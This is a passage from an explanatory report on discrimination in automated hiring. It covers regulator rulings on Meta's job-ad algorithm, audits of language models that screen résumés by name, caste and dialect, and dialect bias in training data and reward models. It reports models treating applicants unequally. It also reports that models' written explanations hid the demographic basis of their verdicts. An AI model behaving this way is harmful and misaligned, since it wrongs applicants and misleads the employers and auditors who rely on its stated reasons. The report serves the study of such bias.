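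The Dutch regulator, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, decided first. On 18 February 2025 it found that Facebook had reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the women's rights group that brought the complaint with Global Witness, says in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, along with data such as age, interests and location. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The institute did not find age discrimination, although the complainants' tests had shown differences by age.

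France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes its finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". The watchdog classed this as indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and, according to Anadolu Agency, gave the company three months to do so. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (November 2025).

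The problem also occurs on Google. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was using Google to advertise help for people starting businesses. The agency wanted half its audience to be female, but between April and November 2024 Google showed the advertisements disproportionately to users it had labelled male. The agency reduced the skew by dividing its budget between campaigns, including some aimed at women or men. American employers cannot do this when they advertise a vacancy, because the platforms forbid advertisers to target job advertisements by sex. The ban that stops employers from deliberately excluding women therefore also stops them from correcting a platform's skew.

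### Choosing whom to interview

If a platform underestimates women's interest in a job and therefore rarely shows it to them, it collects few clicks that could correct the estimate. Screening tools have the same difficulty with the applicants they reject. Li and colleagues treat hiring as a choice between exploitation, which means selecting from groups with a proven record, and exploration, which means selecting from less familiar groups to learn how good they are. Conventional screening models only exploit. The researchers built one that also explores, by ranking candidates on an optimistic estimate called an upper confidence bound:

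- Conventional score = predicted probability of being hired after an interview
- Exploration score = the same probability + a bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is larger for candidates unlike those the company has interviewed before. HR Dive gives an unusual college major, a different region and a unique work history as examples of what can earn one.

Suppose Anna and Ben apply for one interview slot. Anna studied economics, as hundreds of earlier interviewees did, while Ben studied linguistics, as very few did. In a simple version of the rule, the prediction is the proportion p of similar interviewees who were hired. The bonus is the standard error of that proportion, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the number of similar interviewees.

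| Candidate | Similar people interviewed | Hired | Prediction | Bonus | Exploration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 400 | 80 | 20% | 2.0 points | 22.0% |
| Ben | 25 | 4 | 16% | 7.3 points | 23.3% |

A conventional model selects Anna for an interview. It will also choose the next economist over the next linguist, so its estimate for linguists will stay at 16% even if the first 25 were an unlucky sample. The exploration model selects Ben and adds the result of his interview to its records. If the company interviews 13 more linguists and hires two, the prediction stays at about 16% but the bonus shrinks to 5.9 points, which brings the total to 21.7% and puts economists ahead again. If the company hires five of the 13, the prediction rises to 24%, and even a conventional model would start choosing linguists.

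Li and colleagues tested the exploration model on the same company's applications as the conventional model, which had raised the hiring rate but more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews. The exploration model also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate, and they report that it selected a more diverse group than the recruiters had. Choosing better candidates therefore did not require reducing the Black and Hispanic share of interviews. In an extension, the researchers simulated changes in applicants' hiring potential over time, and the exploration models learned about the changes more effectively.

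Exploration corrects for a shortage of data about a group, but not for a biased label. If interviewers unfairly reject linguists, the model will learn from those rejections, the bonus will shrink, and linguists will lose their interviews again. In the short term, the employer also has to give some interviews to people with a lower predicted chance of success.

The bonus rewards any kind of unfamiliarity, so an applicant from any racial group can earn one with an unusual degree. But if the model takes race as an input, the size of the bonus may depend partly on the applicant's race, which would be legally hard to distinguish from disparate treatment.

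## Language models that read résumés

A conventional screening model has to learn from data on thousands of past applicants. A large language model can judge a résumé without that data, so an employer with no hiring records can start screening as soon as someone has written a prompt. Pretraining and post-training then shape the model's judgments, and the employer's own past decisions have no effect on them.

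### From prompt to verdict

The screening software sends the model a system prompt, a job description and a résumé as a single text. The prompt sets the form of the answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six forms using 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India: a shortlist-or-reject verdict, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two applicants, and a ranking of four.

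A model's verdict on whether to shortlist a candidate can hide differences that a score reveals. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When they asked for a verdict instead, the model shortlisted all three versions every time.

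When a model compares two applicants directly, the result depends on their order. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first.

### How a name changes the answer

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the whole input, including the applicant's name. In its pretraining documents, names common in different racial groups appear near different places, jobs and schools. The name "Lakisha" can therefore change the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question such as "Should we interview this applicant?", even if the prompt doesn't mention race.

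Auditors often set the model to always choose the most probable word. Suppose changing the name on a résumé from Emily to Lakisha lowers the probability of "yes" by one percentage point.

| Applicant | "Yes" for Emily | "Yes" for Lakisha | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 89% | yes, yes |
| Borderline | 50.5% | 49.5% | yes, no |
| Weak | 10% | 9% | no, no |

An applicant's name changes the model's decision only if the applicant is borderline. The size of a callback gap therefore depends on both how many applicants are borderline and how strongly names influence the model.

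Other systems rank résumés by their similarity to the job description, without asking a model to judge them. They use an embedding model, a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers (its embedding) so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to one. It then multiplies each number in the job description's list by the matching number in the résumé's and adds up the products to get the cosine similarity.

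Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect of a name. If the job's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the résumé's is (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If adding a name changes the résumé's embedding to (0.82, 0.57), the similarity drops to about 0.95, which may lower the applicant's ranking.

### Résumé matching in 2024

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé, using 20 first names for each combination of race and sex. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American.

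For each job description, the researchers selected the 10% of résumés most similar to it and checked whether one group was over-represented. With three models and nine occupations, this made 27 tests for each comparison.

| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names, Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men, women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
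| White men, Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women, Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women, White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

These are percentages of tests, not of applicants, and they do not show how large the disadvantage was. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), the researchers' own summary for the Brookings Institution, blurs this distinction by saying that résumés with Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with Black women's. The figures in the first row cannot come from 27 tests, because each test would count for 3.7%. They roughly fit 69, 7 and 5 out of 81, so that row may combine results from three selection cut-offs.

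The racial result depends heavily on the choice of names. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to match the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have favoured common names rather than White ones. That would still hurt Black applicants if their names are rarer, but it would also hurt White applicants with unusual names.

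When the researchers cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant difference between men and women rose from 63% to 85%. The name makes up more of a shorter résumé, so it probably has more influence on the embedding.

### The reversal after 2023

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models that gave yes-or-no verdicts, and most of the newer ones showed the opposite racial bias. The researchers created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name.

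GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. The gap comes entirely from the other 1,396 pairs. The model accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 of them and only the one with the Black name in 443.

Callback gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split would be if names made no difference. Each unequal pair would then be like a coin toss, with about 698 going each way. If b and c are the two counts of unequal pairs, the test statistic is:

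χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty and above 10.83 about one time in a thousand, so it cannot plausibly explain 185.6. The test treats every pair as independent, but four pairs share each posting, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

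The gap is real but small. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so the impact ratio is about 0.98. The difference looks larger in the rejection rates, which were roughly 10% for applicants with Black names and 8% for those with White names.

The table shows eight of the fourteen models. Positive gaps favour White or male applicants, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

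| Model | Release year | Callback rate in race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
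| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. The results for two of the nine, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

A gap that favours Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment, because the two applicants in a pair have the same qualifications and a model that accepts only one of them is responding to the name. None of the race gaps would fail the four-fifths rule, but Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap probably would. If its callback rate was also 25% for men and women together, as the paper reports, a gap of 5.80 points means it accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79.

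### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the pro-White patterns in its pretraining documents, that later post-training pushed models towards favouring minority names, and that more mature methods have since brought some models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this sequence, with race gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The race and gender gaps are also correlated across models, as one would expect if the same training had shifted both.

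But this is only a hypothesis. The panel contains only one model from 2023, and it had also been post-trained. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B came out four months apart, yet their race gaps differ by almost three points, so release date cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues did not test the hypothesis directly by giving the same pairs of applicants to a pretrained model and to its post-trained version.

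Evidence on gender fits the timeline less well. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis that tested seven models of GPT-3.5-turbo's generation, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Across all seven, women were about 14% more likely than men with identical résumés to get a "hire" verdict. At least some models, with some prompts, may therefore have favoured women in hiring before the supposed reversal.

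### Adding company details

A model that appears fair in a simple test can favour one group when the prompt is more like a real employer's. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to signal race and sex. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. The racial gaps were close to zero in the simple version of the test.

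The researchers then added details about Meta, including its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Across the models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points. Any bias that appeared favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

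Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict removed the racial gap. The gap came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. They used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. A stricter standard may put different applicants near the borderline, where a name can change the verdict. That could explain why the gap changes size, but not why it favours Black applicants.

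Meta's careers page praises diversity, which might have prompted the models to favour under-represented groups. Karvonen and Marks deleted all the diversity-related phrases to test this, and gaps of a similar size remained. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced biases in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts, even the "realistic" ones, typically lacked a detailed job description, which most real screening tools would have.

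Models still showed bias when résumés had no names. In another test, the researchers added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The colleges were Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and Georgetown University and Emory University, which are mostly White. Models favoured the applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse. Amazon's résumé scorer had also reacted to colleges, but it marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

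A college can also signal prestige, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate prestige from race. Their best evidence that race mattered is that the gap shrank when they edited the models' internal representations of race.

The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found none that gave race or sex as a reason. They also looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's verdict changed with the race or sex suggested by the applicant's name, and again found no such explanation.

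### Salary estimates

Men had the advantage in the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert.

When the models were prompted to consider the entire profile, their average estimate was higher for male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the average estimate for women. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

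These results do not isolate the effect of a name. The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in honorifics, pronouns and descriptive wording. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". To separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and gave some male names the female wording and some female names the male wording.

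DeepSeek, in the role of a regular recruiter, gave this breakdown:

- Male name, honorific and pronouns: +1.47%
- Male descriptive wording: +1.03%
- Total gap: +2.50%

The name, honorific and pronouns therefore accounted for 59% of DeepSeek's gap. This follow-up tested four models in both roles. In four of the eight cases, the name, honorific and pronouns had a statistically significant effect and accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap. Male wording raised the estimate in all eight cases. Some of the wording effect may be a response to apparently relevant experience, since a phrase such as "technical lead" may also suggest a different kind of job.

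The five models in the study were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Several were already old in 2026, and the follow-up covered only four because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. The study is good evidence that these models respond to gendered cues, but weak evidence about the newest models.

### Why the audits disagree

Differences between model generations cannot explain every disagreement, because the same model can favour different groups in different tests. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, but its salary estimates were about 1% higher for the male versions in Keita and colleagues' test. The tests differed in both task and cues. Changing the name, honorific and pronouns had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates when the descriptive wording stayed the same, so much of the contrast may come from that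 wording.

Gerszberg and colleagues tested the effect of the task more cleanly by asking different questions about the same names and résumés. The models they tested were more likely to hire women and generally rated them as better qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them lower pay. Across all industries, the pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar. A tool that passes an audit of its interview decisions can therefore still recommend unequal pay.

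Averages by race or sex can also hide differences between subgroups. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues, in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés. The model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. A test that compared only men with women would not have shown the penalty for Black men.

The hiring context given to a model also affects the race gap. Gao and colleagues gave their models the employer's name, the job title and the location, but no description of the company's culture and no limit on how many applicants to accept. Their largest race gap was 3 points, compared with 12 points in the tests by Karvonen and Marks. The two studies also used different résumés and models, which may have contributed to the difference.

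An audit can create an apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open models on 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés. In most versions, a final section on community activities and interests suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The researchers compared these versions with copies that lacked the section, and did not let the models call a tie. This design produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo applicants, which looks like severe discrimination.

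Most of the choices had little to do with ethnicity. The models strongly favoured whichever résumé came first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity disappeared. When the models scored applicants separately, the differences between minority and Anglo applicants averaged less than 0.13 points out of 100. In a preregistered audit that Roy and colleagues cite, Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found that ties and order effects were comparable in size to the demographic effects.

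Forcing a model to choose between two equal applicants can be realistic, since an employer with one interview slot has to break ties. But the choice doesn't show how much higher the model rates the applicant it picks. The test also needs to control for order, since the model may tend to pick the first or the second applicant listed.

### Singapore and India

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found bias in Singapore without using names. They took 100 résumés and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies stereotypically associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. For example, "Mosque volunteering" suggested a Malay applicant. They tested 18 models on the 4,000 new résumés, and the outcomes tended to favour those with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

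Tan and colleagues allowed ties and tested each pair in both orders, so a ban on ties cannot explain their result. Their scoring test is harder to interpret because it counts how often each group gets the highest score for a job, so a one-point lead matters as much as a twenty-point lead. When Chen and Xiao used the same measure, the estimates were very uncertain and the ranking of ethnic groups changed unpredictably between models. The two studies also used different models and cues, so their different conclusions could both be correct.

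Deleting names did not hide ethnicity in any of the studies. In Singapore, language was the main clue. With all four kinds of marker present, Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity with an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.97. With none of them, the score was 0.13. The Australian résumés listed only English, yet the models identified the intended group about 76% of the time. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, but with faint clues the success rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. However, the Australian résumés' scores differed very little between groups, which suggests that the models made little use of this information when scoring.

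Evidence on caste in India is mixed. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the constitutional categories for historically excluded groups, with other Indian surnames. They found no statistically significant association between surname category and scores or shortlisting across four recent models. They also cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

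Individual scores could still differ sharply. For one version of an orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek gave 30 out of 100 to "Rahul Damor", who has a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname, and 70 to "Rahul Tiwari". In another example, Nemotron gave 78 to "Sneha Yadav", whose surname the researchers associate with a reserved category, and 55 to "Sneha Jha". The researchers picked out these examples after running the tests, so the gaps may reflect random variation rather than caste. But even if there is no bias on average, a 40-point difference could decide the outcome for an applicant.

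*Invisible Filters* (2025) examined interviews instead of résumés. Four models rated transcripts of Indian interviews under names chosen to signal caste, region or gender. Caste and region had no significant effect, and the small gender effects did not hold up in pairwise comparisons. Tan and colleagues note that the study also found a bias against Indian transcripts compared with British ones, linked to the speakers' language rather than to explicit signs of identity.

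## Dialect and wording as signals of race

A language model can infer an applicant's race from the way she writes, as well as from her name or college. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. "He be driving", for instance, means that he drives habitually, and "He at home" leaves out the "is" that standard English requires.

A model may describe Black Americans warmly when a question names them, yet rate the writer of a message in African American English as lazy or ignorant. During post-training, human raters can easily spot an insulting answer about Black people and mark it down. A message in dialect may never mention race, so the raters have nothing obvious to correct, and the associations the model learned in pretraining can remain.

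### Matched-guise probing

Linguists study prejudice against dialects by playing recordings to listeners and asking what they think of the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this "matched guise" technique to language models. Their test works as follows:

1. Take a message in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the same message in standard English ("I am so happy...").
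2. Put each version into an unfinished sentence: A person who says "..." tends to be
3. Record the probability that the model gives to a particular next word, such as "lazy".
4. Divide the probability after the dialect version by the probability after the standard one, and take the natural logarithm.
5. Average the results over many messages and several wordings of the sentence.

If the probability of "lazy" is 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, the score is ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = +0.41. A score of zero would mean that dialect made no difference. The two prompts have the same meaning and neither mentions race, so the dialect must account for any consistent gap.

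The researchers used 2,019 tweets with standard English translations. Because dialect and topic often go together in real writing, they also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

### Results for GPT-4 and earlier models

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study's 2024 preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans when they were named explicitly, and with the dialect alone.

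| Model | African Americans, named | Dialect only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The researchers compared these lists with a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the human stereotypes in any of those studies. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard English could not adequately explain the result.

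A description can be positive and still stereotype people. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini portrayed African Americans in stereotyped ways while using extremely positive language.

Hofmann and colleagues then had the models match writers to 84 occupations. The models gave a typical occupation a probability about 4.5% lower after a message in African American English (average score −0.046). The occupations least associated with the dialect included professor, psychologist and economist, and the most associated included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in the occupations' prestige.

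In two further tests, the models judged hypothetical defendants from a single tweet. They convicted 68.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers, although one of the five model families, T5, did not show this sentencing gap. These figures measure the models' associations and do not predict verdicts, because no court would decide a case on a tweet.

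The researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained with human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was, to see what that training had changed. They used people's ratings of the adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the two rows grew from 0.93 to 2.08. Hofmann and colleagues therefore write that human feedback made the discrepancy worse, but the prejudice against the dialect did not change significantly. The comparison also uses only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

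### Comparing two writers side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models with the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model listed as GPT-4.0-mini (presumably GPT-4o-mini) rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits that form six opposing pairs, such as politeness and rudeness. They rated the tweets one at a time in one condition and in pairs in another.

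The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated tweets one at a time, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation, in favour of standard English, and below 0.2 for determination.

The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average, and the number of traits with a d above 0.5 went from eight to eleven. The table gives the average side-by-side ratings, with standard English first and African American English second.

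| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84, 3.03 | 3.51, 2.87 | 3.31, 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01, 2.61 | 3.13, 2.82 | 2.89, 2.30 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03, 3.29 | 2.57, 3.23 | 2.70, 4.11 |
| Incoherence | 1.93, 3.14 | 2.80, 2.22 | 1.84, 3.24 |
| Determination | 3.01, 2.79 | 3.48, 3.20 | 3.03, 3.00 |

GPT-4.0-mini's incoherence ratings show the opposite pattern from the rest. They also conflict with the researchers' statement that this model gave standard English lower scores on negative traits, so the table may contain an error.

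In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, Llama-3.1-8B favoured applicants with Black names by 3 percentage points. But the same model rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent. A test that changes only names could therefore miss a bias against the dialect, or suggest the opposite bias.

Side-by-side comparison matters for recruiting because employers often use software to rank applicants against each other. But the size of the increase is uncertain, and other versions of Llama did not consistently show it. Llama-3.1-8B refused to rate about 40% of the tweets when they were shown alone but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. The prompt that names the dialects also puts the standard version first. If the researchers always used that order, position may explain some of the gap, as it did when models chose between résumés.

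### Naming the dialect

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. They state in their abstract that this made the bias worse, but their detailed results are mixed. Naming the dialect increased the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini when the tweets appeared side by side, but reduced them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B when each tweet appeared alone.

Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contrary to the 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models describe African Americans favourably when a prompt names them. However, the earlier study asked about a group of people without showing a message, whereas the later one named a dialect and still showed the tweet, so a model could easily describe the group favourably in the first test and give the tweet a lower rating in the second.

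### Fine-tuning on matched pairs

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias from Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on matched pairs. They trained the model to give both versions in each pair the rating it had given the standard version on its own.

This reduced the effect size for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets alone. The paper has three different lists of the traits that improved. Articulation, for example, is on the list in the introduction, but its gap grew according to the results section. In side-by-side ratings, the gaps shrank for only four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight. Instructing the model to ignore dialect also had mixed effects, which varied with the wording of the prompt.

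### Possible causes in the training data

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to look for African American English in 12 openly available pretraining collections. They found it in 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama. The highest share they report is 0.18%, for RedPajama-v2, although the document counts in the same table imply about 0.39%. The share was 0.0009% in a baseline collection that keeps only highly educational pages.

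Even these shares may be too high. Three native speakers checked a sample of the documents that the classifier had picked from a collection called C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

Filtering removes some of the little African American English in the training data. C4's developers deleted every page that contained a word on a block list. Deas and colleagues found that this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had marked as African American English. They also tested 16 newer filters, including toxicity classifiers, which score how hateful or abusive a text is. Thirteen were more likely to remove web pages in African American English than pages in the English associated with White Americans.

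A shortage of examples could explain why a model misunderstands the dialect, but not why it associates the dialect with laziness. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models understood African American English better and were more prejudiced against it. The content of the documents is a more likely source of the stereotypes. C4 contains rap lyrics, advertisements in which companies imitate the dialect, and other text that native speakers doubted a native speaker had written. The annotators judged that 24.5% of the dialect texts they rated in the filtered version reinforced stereotypes, but they hardly ever agreed on which ones. Deas and colleagues did not train any models on these collections, so the link between the texts and biased ratings remains a hypothesis.

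Post-training may add further bias. Developers often use a reward model, which learns from human ratings and then scores a chatbot's possible replies in place of a person. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. The researchers then used rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American English. The models' accuracy in picking the better reply fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

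All 17 models also gave higher scores to standard English than to the rule-based translations, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. On pairs of texts written by people, six scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The first result may therefore partly reflect the awkwardness of the translations, which native speakers had rated as only moderately natural. Mire and colleagues did not test whether training a chatbot with a reward model that favours standard English makes its judgements of people who write in dialect more negative.

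### From tweets to job applications

A person who tweets in African American English may well write her résumé in standard English. The tweet experiments do not show how often the dialect appears in the text a screening tool processes, or whether it changes a hiring decision when the model also has the applicant's qualifications. The dialect seems more likely to appear in transcripts of recorded interviews, or in social media posts if an employer collects them.

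Two experiments are closer to hiring because they used interview answers, although neither tested African American English. In *Invisible Filters*, GPT-4o rated Indian interview transcripts lower than British ones on all four qualities it scored, including hireability, but the transcripts may have differed in substance as well as style. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) controlled for substance by giving models confident and hedged versions of equivalent answers to ten interview questions. The models rated the confident versions higher, so wording can affect a candidate's rating even when the content is the same.

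The newest models in the dialect experiments date from 2024. Later models might have lost the bias or reversed it, as many did with names, but the tweet studies did not test them.

### The wording of the job posting

The employer's wording can also change how a model treats candidates of different races. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 20 pairs of job postings with the same job title. In each pair, one posting used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases that can signal exclusion, such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style".

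Six small models, which anyone can download, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidate's profile gave a race but no work history or qualifications.

| Candidate | Inclusive posting | Exclusionary posting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

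The researchers describe the exclusionary wording as a penalty for non-White candidates, whose scores fell more than those of White candidates. But White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. The inclusive postings invited under-represented candidates, so the models may have followed the employer's stated preference. Individual models also differed from the average. Under the exclusionary wording, Mistral rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones.

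A similar experiment on gender compared postings full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" with ones that stressed cooperation. The competitive wording lowered women's average score from 7.53 to 6.72. Men's average fell from 7.11 to 6.85, but that drop was not statistically significant.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested whether the wording or the racial label caused the differences between groups by removing the label, but only in a separate task in which the model played a job seeker and rated its interest in the job. The exclusionary wording lowered interest by 0.73 points without a label, 0.68 for a White job seeker and 1.60 for a Black one. The researchers concluded that the label was the main cause of the racial differences.

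The design almost guaranteed that conclusion, because only the label distinguished the groups. The unlabelled job seeker's scores (8.18 and 7.45) are more informative because they nearly matched the White job seeker's (8.11 and 7.42), which suggests that the models treated White as the default. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that explicit labels and nearly empty profiles probably made the effects larger than they would be with full résumés.

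## From a score to a rejection: recruiters, vendors and the courts

A low score affects an applicant only when an employer acts on it. Some employers let software reject everyone who scores below a fixed mark. Others give recruiters a ranked list, or labels such as "good" or "fair", and let them decide whom to reject.

### Cut-offs and ranked lists

Suppose a screening tool gives men an average score of 50 and women an average of 48. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so they overlap almost completely. The effect of the two-point difference depends on where the employer sets the cut-off.

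| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 0.94 |
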